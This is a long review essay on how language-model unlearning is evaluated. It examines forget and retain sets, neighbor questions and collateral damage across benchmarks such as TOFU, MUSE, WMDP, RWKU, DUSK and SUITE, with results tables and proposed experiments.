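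To simulate a realistic request, Lee and colleagues made the retain text in the Books task differ from the forget text. The model has to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what a fan wiki says about them. A publisher might well want this, since the wiki is not the publisher's text. But the novels and the wiki share many facts, so the model has to both forget and keep those facts.

In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured both this overlap and how much of the text MUSE's questions cover. Their tool, LUCID, converts a text into a list of simple facts, each made of two things and a relation, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). It found 24,763 facts in the News forget text and 41,123 in the Books novels. They counted a fact as covered if the two things it connects matched those in one of MUSE's questions about the forget text. By this generous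 rule, the questions covered 193 News facts, or 0.78%, and 2,922 Books facts, or 7.11%.

They then removed every fact that also appeared in the retain text, which was about a third of the facts in each task. In Books, the number of facts covered by the forgetting questions fell from 2,922 to 473, so 84% of them were also in the text the model was supposed to keep. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore score badly on the forgetting questions.

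Overlap between the forget and retain sets has a large effect on scores. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write 126,224 questions about the News facts, of which 69,609 remained after they removed the overlap. One unlearned model still matched the reference answer word for word on 18,166 questions in the larger set but only 4,853 in the smaller. Nearly three quarters of its apparent failures to forget therefore involved knowledge it was allowed to have. Tuning a method to lower the uncorrected score favors destroying part of the retain set.

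These figures are approximate, because only 76% of the extracted News facts and 61% of the Books facts were accurate in the samples that Jiang and colleagues checked by hand. They audited only the questions about forgotten text and left those about retained text to future work. In News, the retain text is twice as long as the forget text (1.6 million tokens against 0.8 million), so MUSE's questions probably cover it no better unless there are far more of them.

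### WMDP: the retain corpora that nobody trained on

The WMDP benchmark, from the paper that reported the loss of introductory virology, deals most directly with dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues could not publish truly dangerous questions, so their experts wrote questions that are close to the dangerous material or are needed to understand it. They hope that a model that fails these questions will also fail the dangerous ones. Some evidence supports this. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and models scored about the same on them as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

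On the retain side, they first built a corpus for each field. For biology, they sampled papers from across general biology in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They left out papers in the forget set and any that matched keywords from the benchmark's hazard categories, which include dual-use virology, reverse genetics and viral vector research. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, using six search terms: data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming.

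They then trained on Wikitext instead and released the two unused corpora, encouraging others to try them for more precise unlearning.

That suggestion is reasonable, but the corpora would probably help least where the damage was worst. A keyword filter that excludes hazardous virology is likely to exclude much harmless virology too, because the two share a vocabulary. None of the six GitHub search terms is about security. In both fields, the forget corpus covers the dangerous material and the retain corpus covers fairly distant subjects, so neither includes the harmless material closest to the dangerous part. Any retain set built by excluding whatever resembles the forget set will have the same gap.

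### What the closest MMLU subjects show

Li and colleagues used MMLU and MT-Bench, which scores a model's side of a conversation, to test what abilities remained after unlearning. They reported separate results for the four MMLU subjects closest to the removed knowledge. The scores below, in percent, come from a version of the paper that used CUT, a method closely related to RMU. CUT steers activations along the difference between a prompt that calls the model a novice in a hazardous topic and one that calls it an expert, while RMU steers them in random directions. Both methods use the same kind of retain loss. Yi-34B is an open chat model about five times the size of Zephyr-7B.

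| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Virology scores fell to about the level of guessing in both models. Li and colleagues say the method preserves college biology and college computer science, which is fair for Zephyr-7B, but the larger model lost 15 points in college computer science and 38 in computer security.

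The loss in computer security affected knowledge that Li and colleagues wanted to keep. Their chart of hazard levels lists general computer security among the basic knowledge to preserve, with the example that ransomware is a type of malware. They also had a test that could detect the loss. But as they acknowledge, a method that trains on Wikitext "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain".

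### How well the questions match the forget corpus

TOFU and MUSE take their questions from the text to be forgotten, but many questions in WMDP's cybersecurity half seem to have little to do with its forget text.

SHRED, Hu and colleagues' method without a retain set, lowered the cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points at settings that did not ruin the MMLU score. To investigate, they searched the forget corpus for every word of at least seven letters in each correct answer, excluding common filler words. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

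Many of those matches do not reflect shared knowledge. Hu and colleagues read the first five for cybersecurity and judged that only one did. A question about how Windows stores passwords had matched because its answer contains the word "special" and a document about graphics memory on Android phones contains "specially". The genuine match was a question about setting up an attack toolkit, where the corpus contains the same command with a different option. From this they estimate that the corpus contains the knowledge tested by 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

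Five questions are far too few for such an estimate, and a fifth of 46.1% is nearer 9% anyway. The 46.1% is also rough, because answers made up of numbers or short words contain nothing to match. Hu and colleagues also had a reason to look for flaws in the benchmark, since their method did poorly on it. Still, their examples make it hard to believe that the corpus contains the answers to most of the questions.

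If so, a method can score well on this half of WMDP only by also damaging knowledge that the forget corpus does not contain. Li and colleagues intended something like this, because they wanted methods that could remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge given a limited sample of it. But the benchmark counts the damage as successful forgetting when the model can no longer answer a question about exploiting a program, and as collateral damage when it can no longer answer one about what a firewall does. Only the questions chosen for the two tests clearly mark this difference. Nothing in the forget corpus marks it, and the retain text, which consists of Wikipedia articles, hardly does.

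### How MMLU came to be called a retain set

Li and colleagues used "retain set" for Wikitext, the text they trained on, and used MMLU as a test. Within three months, *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the term to tests instead. It describes Li and colleagues' benchmark, WMDP, as having Wikitext as its "retain corpus" and MMLU and MT-Bench as its "retain set". It also describes an older task about Harry Potter as having two common-sense tests, Winogrande and HellaSwag, as its retain set.

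Jin and colleagues consistently use "corpus" for training data and "set" for test data. But elsewhere "retain set" means the data a method trains to preserve, and a reader who knows that meaning and sees MMLU described as WMDP's retain set will conclude that the training protects MMLU's 57 subjects. No part of the training protects them directly, as the loss of virology shows.

The original paper defines most of MMLU as knowledge to keep in only one place, a set of three small additional benchmarks. In these, a model must unlearn the MMLU subjects on economics, law or physics and retain all the others. Li and colleagues picked these fields because they seemed fairly separate from the rest of MMLU. Removing physics barely hurt mathematics, which fell from 34.6% to 33.5%. Removing economics lowered econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%, and removing law lowered jurisprudence, the theory of law,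 from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing one field can evidently damage another that looks separate in a list of school subjects.

The looser usage is now normal in work on capabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines forget and retain sets as curated examples of unwanted and wanted abilities, which need not be part of the training data. In one experiment, a small model trains on arithmetic and English web pages and must then unlearn multiplication and division. The retain set consists of addition and subtraction problems, and the retain score is accuracy on further problems of the same kind. Neither set covers English, so the retain score would not reflect a loss of English ability.

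### RWKU: a benchmark without retain text

Jin and colleagues thought that giving a method both the text to forget and a sample of retain data makes unlearning look easier than it is. Supplying the forget text can leak the material someone wants removed, and finding every document from which a model learned a fact is nearly impossible. They also argue that any difference between a small retain sample and the full training data can affect the model. Their benchmark, RWKU, therefore gives a method only the model and the name of a person to forget, such as Stephen King. They suggest having the model write passages about the person and using those as the forget text.

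Jin and colleagues chose as targets 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, ranked by page views, because they wanted knowledge that models had picked up in ordinary training rather than in a special round of fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues had dismissed such people as unrealistic targets. Both have a point, and a method that works on knowledge from one kind of training may not work on knowledge from the other.

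RWKU has the most extensive tests of the four. Its neighbor set contains 11,379 questions about people and things that the target's Wikipedia page links to. Jin and colleagues selected these neighbors by popularity and with GPT-4's help. They built the questions the same way as those about the target, and kept only the ones that Llama 3 8B, a widely used open model, could already answer. RWKU's general tests cover knowledge (with MMLU), reasoning, truthfulness, trivia and fluency. The fluency test measures how varied the wording of the model's answers is, not how good the answers are.

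Selecting by popularity probably leaves out the people about whom a model's knowledge is most fragile. Stephen King's page links to many well-known novels and films, but also to editors and local figures who may appear in only a few documents. If unlearning King erased the model's limited knowledge of these people, RWKU would be unlikely to detect the loss.

When a benchmark leaves out the retain text, the choice passes to whoever runs it. Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with seven other methods on RWKU, which supplies no retain text, and six of the seven still trained on a retain set.

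### The case for fixed tests

These benchmarks addressed a real problem in how unlearning was evaluated. Maini and colleagues described evaluation at the time as "somewhat ad hoc". Li and colleagues complained that AI companies tested for hazardous knowledge in private, by hand and on a few specific risks, so outside researchers could not tell whether a remedy worked. They responded with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to write and that anyone can now run automatically for almost nothing.

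Common tests let researchers compare unlearning methods. On Zephyr-7B, an earlier method called LLMU lowered hazardous biology accuracy only from 65.5% to 59.5% and reduced MMLU to 45.2%, while CUT lowered biology accuracy to 29.3% and kept MMLU at 57.0%. Nobody could have made that comparison if each method had been tested only on its inventor's own questions. Using such tests, Maini and colleagues found that none of their baseline methods unlearned effectively, and Lee and colleagues found that most of the eight methods they tried damaged utility. Researchers could detect the loss of virology because MMLU is a standard test with labeled subjects.

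Shared benchmarks are also quick to run. Yang and colleagues report in UnlearningSoup that, on TOFU with a small Llama model, one training run took 10 to 20 minutes depending on the method, a full evaluation took under 3 minutes, and a single measure took 3 seconds. Creating a new set of expert questions for each forgetting request would take far longer and make results harder to compare.

This is a good case for having fixed tests, and I would not want the field to go back to what came before them.

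That argument is weaker for the particular things these tests protect, because researchers use the scores to choose the retain data and the settings, as well as reporting them.

Li and colleagues chose Wikitext over their own biology papers because it gave better results. They also chose the weight of the retain loss by trying values from 1 to 10,000, and settled on 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. UnlearningSoup goes further and blends the parameters of several unlearned models, keeping whichever blend has the lowest value of

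DS = 100 × √( F² + (1 − K)² ),

where F is the model's score on the forget questions and K its score on the retain questions, both between 0 and 1. A model with F = 0.1 and K = 0.8 gets 22.4, and so does one with F = 0.2 and K = 0.9. The formula therefore sets another exchange rate between forgetting and keeping, and knowledge outside the retain questions does not enter into it.

Some of this would be easy to improve. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* describes its MMLU test as focusing on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, but its results table has a single MMLU column. Running MMLU already produces separate scores for virology and computer security, so the table could report them with two more columns.

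## Which knowledge counts as a neighbor of what is removed

MMLU happens to test two subjects close to what unlearning on WMDP removes, but most forget sets have no existing test of the knowledge around them. Researchers who want one have to build a neighbor set, and they must first define "close".

Suppose a model must forget J. K. Rowling, and the forget set includes the question "When was J. K. Rowling born?" Researchers have defined closeness in at least five ways, and each would produce a different neighbor set.

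| Definition | Example | Loss it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same profession | On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot? | Knowledge of other writers |
| Linked person | What was Emma Watson's first lead role? | Knowledge of people connected with Rowling |
| Same sentence form | When was Nelson Mandela born? | One kind of fact about anybody |
| Shared facts | A fact about Rowling found both in a deleted article and on Wikipedia | Facts that other sources still support |
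| Distance in embedding space | Passages whose embeddings lie near those of the deleted text | Whatever the embedding model places nearby |

If unlearning Rowling ruined the model's memory for birth dates, questions about Twain's jobs and Watson's films would not reveal the damage. The definition of a neighbor also affects training when researchers use neighbors as retain data, because a retain loss protects an example only to the extent that its gradient aligns with the retain set's gradient. For hazardous subjects, researchers usually use boundary questions as neighbors, which assumes that neighboring knowledge is knowledge on a similar topic.

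### Questions with the same form

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared three of these definitions. They used 150 questions to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, forget ten public figures. They then tested it on 150 questions about people in the same professions, 182 about people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from the page of one of the ten figures, and 212 that have the same form as a forgotten question but concern other people.

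To measure form, they had GPT-4o replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder, and then calculated

similarity(s₁, s₂) = 1 − Levenshtein distance(s₁, s₂) / length of the longer question.

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Questions with a similarity of at least 0.75 count as having the same form. The profession and link sets contain only questions with a similarity of 0.4 or less, which keeps form from affecting their results.

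Utility, U, is the average of four scores between 0 and 1. They cover word overlap with the correct answer, closeness in meaning to the original model's answer, the probability of the correct answer, and whether the reply agrees with it logically. The relative utility drop is

RUD = 100 × (U_after − U_before) / U_before.

Chang and Lee tested gradient ascent, NPO, direct preference optimization (DPO), and plain fine-tuning on "I don't know" replies. DPO here trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer. A method that causes little forgetting will look harmless, so they tuned all four until their forgetting scores were between 0.65 and 0.75. The table gives the drops in percent, calculated from their scores.

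| Method | Same profession | Linked people | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −42.9 | −42.3 | −51.3 |
| NPO | −42.8 | −42.8 | −51.9 |
| "I don't know" replies | −73.9 | −72.1 | −77.4 |
| DPO | −70.0 | −76.0 | −82.5 |

Performance dropped most on questions of the same form under every method, and the ranking stayed the same when Chang and Lee changed the learning rates. The two older definitions gave nearly the same result as each other, except under DPO. Performance dropped even more on questions that shared both the form and the profession or link.

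Chang and Lee also report this pattern for TOFU, but the scores in their appendix show the opposite. Under gradient ascent, scores fell 35% on same-form questions and 42% on other questions about invented authors. The two losses were equal only under NPO, at 61%. Swapped column headings would explain the mismatch, but until someone checks, the finding depends on the experiment with real people.

A further comparison supports their view that form matters more than topic. The forget set was entirely about people, yet under gradient ascent, scores fell by 51% on questions about people and by 79% to 84% on same-form questions about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. But the table gives gradient ascent and NPO identical scores in those last four categories, which looks like a copying error.

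Chang and Lee also reworded each test question in three ways. Under gradient ascent, the questions that had originally shared the form of the forgotten ones still lost more of their score, 56% against 49%. But both groups ended at about 0.31, and the same-form group lost more because it had started higher, at 0.70 rather than 0.62. In the main experiment, the same-form questions also ended lower, at 0.375 against roughly 0.41, so a common floor can't fully explain the difference in losses there.

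The damage may depend on the kind of fact requested rather than on how the question is worded. Questions like "When was X born?" share a form, but they also all ask for a date of birth, and they still do when reworded.

### What training on those questions gains

Chang and Lee then used each of the three sets as retain data. Averaged over the four methods, training on same-form questions with the ordinary retain loss preserved 14.7 percentage points more of the model's original utility on such questions than training on the other sets did. With the KL loss, the gain was 7.35 points.

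Even after the larger gain, average utility on same-form questions was only 0.41, compared with 0.77 in the original model. The gain also varied by unlearning method. With gradient ascent, utility was 0.54 after training on same-form questions and 0.24 to 0.29 after training on the others, while NPO showed no clear benefit. Chang and Lee mention no separate test questions, so the model may have trained on the same questions used to test it.

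Memorized test questions can't explain all the results. With the KL loss, training on same-form questions preserved the other two sets better than training on those sets did. With the ordinary loss, training on same-profession questions protected those questions the least of the three options. Chang and Lee reasonably conclude that the intuitive choice of retain data can be poor.

They limit their claims to facts about people and to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and do not cover hazardous knowledge or copyrighted text. Their advice would be hard to apply to WMDP anyway, because its biology forget set consists of research papers, which do not repeat a question form.

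### Distance in topic

For ordinary prose, researchers usually measure closeness by topic. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) embedded passages from Wikipedia articles with a small language model and sorted the embeddings into ten clusters, which they treat as topics. From each topic they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately and measured the damage to the deleted passages, to other passages on the same topic and to passages on the other nine topics.

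The main measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. The ratio of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before shows how much harder the text has become to predict. For Llama-3.1-8B under gradient ascent, the average ratio was 5.20 for deleted passages, 3.80 for passages on the same topic and 2.42 for passages on other topics. The order was the same for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and for two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, which raised the perplexity of the deleted passages by a factor of 1.05 to 1.65.

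Higher perplexity need not mean lost knowledge, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and used them to test the Llama models unlearned by gradient ascent. Accuracy started at about 60% and fell by 9.3 points on deleted passages, 3.6 on other passages about the same topic, and 2.9 on passages about other topics. The order matches the perplexity results, but the drop on other topics was four fifths as large as the drop on the same topic. Nearly all of a model's knowledge is about other topics, so a small average loss there could add up to more lost knowledge than a larger average loss on the same topic.

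These experiments used gradient ascent without a retain loss, so the size of the damage is weak evidence of how a carefully tuned method would perform. The pattern across topics is more informative. Some forget sets caused much wider damage than others under identical settings, and some topics were more vulnerable than others whatever the model was forgetting.

### Predicting the damage before unlearning

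Because the damage varied so much, Su and colleagues tried to predict it from the texts alone. For a forget set f and an evaluation set e, they define

ρ = log(perplexity ratio of e) / log(perplexity ratio of f).

A value of 0 means that e was not harmed, and 1 means that it was harmed as much as the deleted passages. The averages above correspond to about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

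They calculated 80 features of each pair, such as the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, the relative length of the passages and the variety of their vocabulary. They then trained a statistical model to predict ρ from these features. The best version explained 53% to 87% of the variation in ρ on topics left out of its training, depending on the language model and unlearning method.

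The order of the predictions matters more than their exact values when deciding which neighbors to test first, but the reported rank correlations conflict. Su and colleagues report a correlation between predicted and actual damage of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. In a control experiment on Llama, which they describe as following the same procedure, the correlations are 0.54 and 0.59. Even if the lower figures are right, the predictor would still be useful for choosing what to test, but it could not replace the test.

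The distance between average embeddings was the strongest single feature. This distance and closely related measures alone gave correlations of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. Adding the other features raised the correlation for NPO to 0.56 but made no difference for UNDIAL. Topic therefore helps predict where damage will occur, though for some methods other features add a good deal to the prediction.

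### Protecting what lies nearby

Su and colleagues used a separate embedding model to decide which texts are close. *GONE* and *What Should LLMs Forget* instead compare representations inside the model that has to forget, which should reflect its own associations more faithfully. *What Should LLMs Forget* then turns this distance into a rule for choosing retain examples during training, called adaptive neighborhood sampling. It ranks all the retain examples from nearest to farthest and draws example x with a probability proportional to

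w(x) = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank(x) / (α · number of retain examples)).

Only the nearest fraction α of examples gets extra weight. If β is 1 and α is 0.1, the nearest example is about twice as likely to appear as a distant one, and this advantage falls to zero at the edge of the nearest tenth.

On RWKU, this sampling raised the score on neighbor questions from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting hardly changed. The original model scored 87.6, so the sampling recovered about a quarter of the lost points. RWKU defines neighbors by Wikipedia links, while the sampling rule uses internal distance, so the gain is some evidence that protecting neighbors under one definition can help neighbors under another.

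Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, split the retain set into an adjacent part and a remote part. Most of their experiments use image classifiers. In one, a model that sorts photographs into 20 broad categories, including fish, has to forget aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish are the adjacent set. An existing method called DELETE lowered accuracy on remote test images from 85.3% to 82.1%, but it lowered accuracy on the other fish from 80.0% to 2.8%.

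The paper's own method first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the remote loss constant. It ignores the adjacent set at this stage because raising the forget loss and preserving performance on the adjacent set would pull the parameters in opposite directions. It then restores performance on the adjacent set, removing from each update any component that would change the forget loss or the remote loss. In the fish experiment, this left 78.2% accuracy on the other fish, 81.1% on remote images and 2.3% on aquarium fish.

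When Cheng and colleagues repaired the classifier while holding only the average forget loss constant, it began to recognize some aquarium fish again and did worse on others, so the average stayed the same. They had to constrain the whole distribution of those losses to prevent this.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a text classifier that wrongly labeled toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. The unlearning was meant to correct these errors, and the adjacent set consisted of harmless sentences about the same people. With the existing method SalUn, accuracy on the harmless sentences fell from 95.5% to 57.6%, while accuracy on sentences about other subjects fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%. Cheng and colleagues' method kept accuracy on the harmless sentences at 85.9%. In all these experiments, the dataset's labels identified the adjacent set. A developer who wants to remove knowledge from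 a language model has no such labels and would first have to define which knowledge counts as adjacent.

### Neighbors inside the forget set

Some knowledge that should survive also appears in the deleted text itself. For example, a deleted news report and Wikipedia may both give the date of an earthquake. MUSE happens to contain a lot of this overlap, and Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to include it.

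One unlearning test uses five documents about 120 invented professors, written in different styles, such as an interview and a feature story. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear nowhere else. The model must forget one document, so it should lose the 12 professors found only there and keep the 60 shared ones, even though they make up five sixths of the professors in that document.

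Jeung and colleagues also retrained a model on the other four documents as a reference. The first three columns of the table show word overlap with the correct answers, and the last shows the average score on six general benchmarks, including MMLU.

| Model | Only in the deleted document | In all five documents | Only in the other documents | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
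| Retrained on four | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

Jeung and colleagues tested nine methods. For all nine, scores on the shared facts were at least 25% below the retrained model's, while scores on the general benchmarks fell by 1% to 12%. For eight of the nine, scores fell proportionally more on the shared facts than on facts found only in the other documents, even though four remaining documents repeat the shared facts. This is probably because the forget loss acts directly on the shared facts.

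A retain loss helped only a little. When Jeung and colleagues added a KL loss on the four remaining documents, the shared score under gradient ascent rose from 50.7 to 56.2 at about the same level of forgetting, even though those documents state every shared fact. To do much better, a method would probably have to leave the shared facts out of the forget loss, and someone would have to identify them first.

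Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first pass in which its score on facts found only in the other documents fell below 70. The methods had forgotten different amounts by then, so comparing the rows does not rank them fairly.

### Losses that retraining would also cause

Not every loss in the DUSK table is collateral damage. Retraining alone lowered the score on facts found only in the other documents from 88.7 to 84.8. Under NPO that score fell by 19.1 points, of which 3.9 would have gone anyway. In general, the change in the loss ℓ on any example x has two parts:

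ℓ_x(unlearned) − ℓ_x(original) = [ℓ_x(retrained) − ℓ_x(original)] + [ℓ_x(unlearned) − ℓ_x(retrained)].

The first bracketed term is the proper consequence of removing the data, and only the second is collateral damage. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* applies this division to individual examples, using image classifiers small enough to retrain. In its main experiment, a classifier must forget half of its training pictures of couches.

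The retrained classifier recognized 49.6% of new couch pictures, compared with 72.1% of all new pictures. An unlearned classifier that recognizes about half of new couches has therefore lost nothing it should have kept, even if the original recognized more. Gradient ascent left couch accuracy at 31.0%, and the 18.6-point gap below the retrained classifier is collateral damage. Influence unlearning came within 0.6 points of the retrained classifier on all new pictures but fell 17.6 points short on couches. Fine-tuning on the retained pictures gave 58.6% on couches, 9 points above the retrained classifier, which suggests that the fine-tuned classifier had not forgotten enough. That result might look like good preservation if it were compared only with the original classifier.

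Measured this way, the damage was again greatest for the pictures most similar to the deleted ones. A proof in the same paper suggests that a longer retain set may not cure this. It concerns methods that train on random labels for the deleted examples and on correct labels for the retained ones. In an idealized logistic regression that uses every retained example, the unlearned model ends up agreeing with the retrained model on all of them. Now take a new example x and write it as r + d, where r is a combination of retained examples and d a combination of deleted ones. The two models' outputs for x, before conversion to probabilities, differ by

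⟨θ_retrained, d⟩.

The difference is zero for examples in the retain set but generally not for new examples that partly resemble the deleted ones. Testing on neighbors drawn from the retain data could therefore show perfect preservation even if the model got worse on similar questions outside that data. The proof covers a much simpler kind of model than a language model, but it is a good reason to test on neighbors that were not used in training.

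Chang and Lee, like Su and colleagues, compare unlearned models only with the original, so the losses they report may include some that retraining without the removed data would also cause. That share is probably tiny when only 50 passages are removed from a huge training corpus. It could be larger for people linked to the person being removed, since removing every document about Rowling would also remove much of what a model has read about Emma Watson.

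### Whether form and topic conflict

Chang and Lee conclude that form matters more than topic, while Su and colleagues find that damage declines with distance in topic. These results are compatible. Su and colleagues used only encyclopedia prose, so form hardly varied. Chang and Lee compared close topics in a different form with more distant people in the same form, but had no set distant in both topic and form, so their experiment can't show how much of the damage to other writers, for example, came from closeness of topic.

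Both effects may come from similarity inside the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies the reverse process, in which further training on harmless data brings forgotten knowledge back. In models unlearned by three different methods, the forgotten questions were closer to questions of the same form than to questions on the same topic, in both representations and gradients. If the same holds during unlearning, form also affects how close two questions are, and an embedding model designed to capture meaning may miss this.

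Peleg and colleagues test both form and topic in one benchmark, SUITE, which covers four subjects: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each subject, they had a language model propose 16 tiers of retained knowledge at increasing distance, then checked them by hand. Tier 0 is the remaining knowledge about the same thing or person, such as the shuttle's first flight. Definitions of neighbors by profession or link leave this tier out because they include only other people.

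SUITE also contains questions that share only their form with a forgotten question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters, and questions that share only a word with it, such as how deep the Challenger Deep is, the deepest known point of the ocean floor. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after it unlearned the disaster. The retain data in this run came from tiers 1 to 5 and included none of the question types shown. PDU, JensUn and JensUn++ are recent unlearning methods, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own.

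| Method | Tier 0 | Same form | Tiers 6–15 | Same word | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44 | 36 | 48 | 70 | 86 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0 | 6 | 19 | 42 | 64 |
| NPO | 16 | 26 | 38 | 58 | 85 |
| PDU | 12 | 20 | 34 | 64 | 87 |
| JensUn | 0 | 24 | 43 | 64 | 88 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 36 | 43 | 70 | 87 |
| RMU | 0 | 34 | 45 | 56 | 84 |

Tier 0 had the largest proportional loss under every method. Under four of the six methods, same-form questions about unrelated things lost a larger share than questions on distant topics. This suggests that topic matters most for very close neighbors, and that beyond them, knowledge that shares only a question form can suffer more than knowledge of a loosely related subject. But this is evidence from one event and one small model, and the scores appear to come from only 25 tier 0 questions and 50 same-form questions,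 so small differences mean little.

The methods also differ in which neighbors they affect. RMU hardly affected questions of the same form, though it did affect every capitalized "Challenger" but not lowercase "challenger". No single neighbor set would be the most sensitive test for all six methods.

When Peleg and colleagues trained on retain data that included tier 0, form and word questions, along with more varied forget questions, overall accuracy on retained knowledge rose for five of the six methods. For gradient ascent, it rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% in the original model. NPO was the exception, falling from 40.8% to 39.8%, though it forgot far more thoroughly. Tier 0 remained the hardest to protect. After the same model unlearned all four subjects one after another, tier 0 accuracy fell from 44% to between 17% and 39%, depending on the method. Peleg and colleagues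 acknowledge that SUITE may have blind spots.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary form and topic independently. For the forgotten question "When was J. K. Rowling born?", the four combinations could be:

| | Same form | Different form |
|---|---|---|
| Close topic | When was Ian McEwan born? | Which prize did Ian McEwan win in 1998? |
| Distant topic | When was Nelson Mandela born? | Which metal is liquid at room temperature? |

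The original model should answer all four groups of questions equally well. Otherwise, groups whose scores fall to the same floor would show different relative drops. None of the questions should be in the retain data. Researchers should also compare the methods at the same level of forgetting, as Chang and Lee did, and repeat the test with several forget sets.

Two additions would show what "form" means. The first would separate wording from the kind of fact requested. "Give Nelson Mandela's date of birth" asks for the same kind of fact in other words, while "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" keeps most of the words but asks for a different kind of fact. The second would vary the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes using GPT-4o to rewrite forgotten questions in many different forms. If the form effect comes from repeating one template in the forget set, such rewriting should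 shrink the form effect without changing the topic effect.

Researchers could also record, before unlearning, how closely each question's gradient aligns with that of the forget set. If performance drops equally on equally aligned questions in all four groups, form and topic are just two ways of being close to the forget set, and it would make more sense to choose neighbors by gradient than by form or topic. If performance still drops more on same-form questions at equal alignment, form has an effect that the initial gradient does not capture. If the experiment used invented people, as DUSK does, instead of Rowling and McEwan, researchers could compare the results with a retrained model to see which losses were collateral. The experiment would not need models larger than the 3 to 8 billion parameters these researchers already use.

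## Losses that average utility scores do not show

Researchers need neighbor sets because a general benchmark averages over too many questions to register the loss of one subject. The size of the effect on MMLU is easy to work out. If subject s has n_s of the N questions and accuracy on it changes by Δ_s, the overall score changes by

Σ (n_s / N) · Δ_s, summed over all subjects.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page lists 14,042 test questions, and EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, puts 166 of them under virology. If accuracy on virology fell from 55% to 25%, the level of guessing, the overall score would fall by (166 / 14,042) × 30 ≈ 0.35 points, or by 0.53 points if all 57 subjects counted equally. The standard error of an accuracy near 57% on this many questions is about 0.42 points, so a reader comparing two published averages could easily mistake the loss of a whole subject for noise.

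Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, reprint Li and colleagues' scores for Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, but this accounts for only about 0.3 points of the one-point fall in average MMLU accuracy.

A developer who suspects a loss in virology can check MMLU's virology score. But MMLU tests most fields at the level of a school or college course, so its subject scores may not show damage to more specialized knowledge.

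### Boundary questions in WMDP++

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya add boundary questions to the WMDP benchmark to create WMDP++. They had GPT-5.2 derive 25 categories from the hazardous questions in each domain, then write four harmless questions per category. For biology, they told it to write questions as technical as the originals about mechanisms, structure, evolutionary history and diagnosis, and to avoid laboratory protocols.

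They tested RMU, NPO, SimNPO, OrthoGrad, and ELM. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that makes no comparison with the original model. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that lies along the retain set's gradients. ELM trains the model to avoid words it associates with expertise. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percent after unlearning biology. "MMLU biology" covers the high-school and college subjects.

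| Method | Hazardous biology | All of MMLU | MMLU biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |

After RMU, accuracy fell by 1 point on MMLU, 3 points on its biology subjects and 51 points on the boundary questions. The subject scores would have shown the loss of virology, but they barely reflected the loss on the boundary questions.

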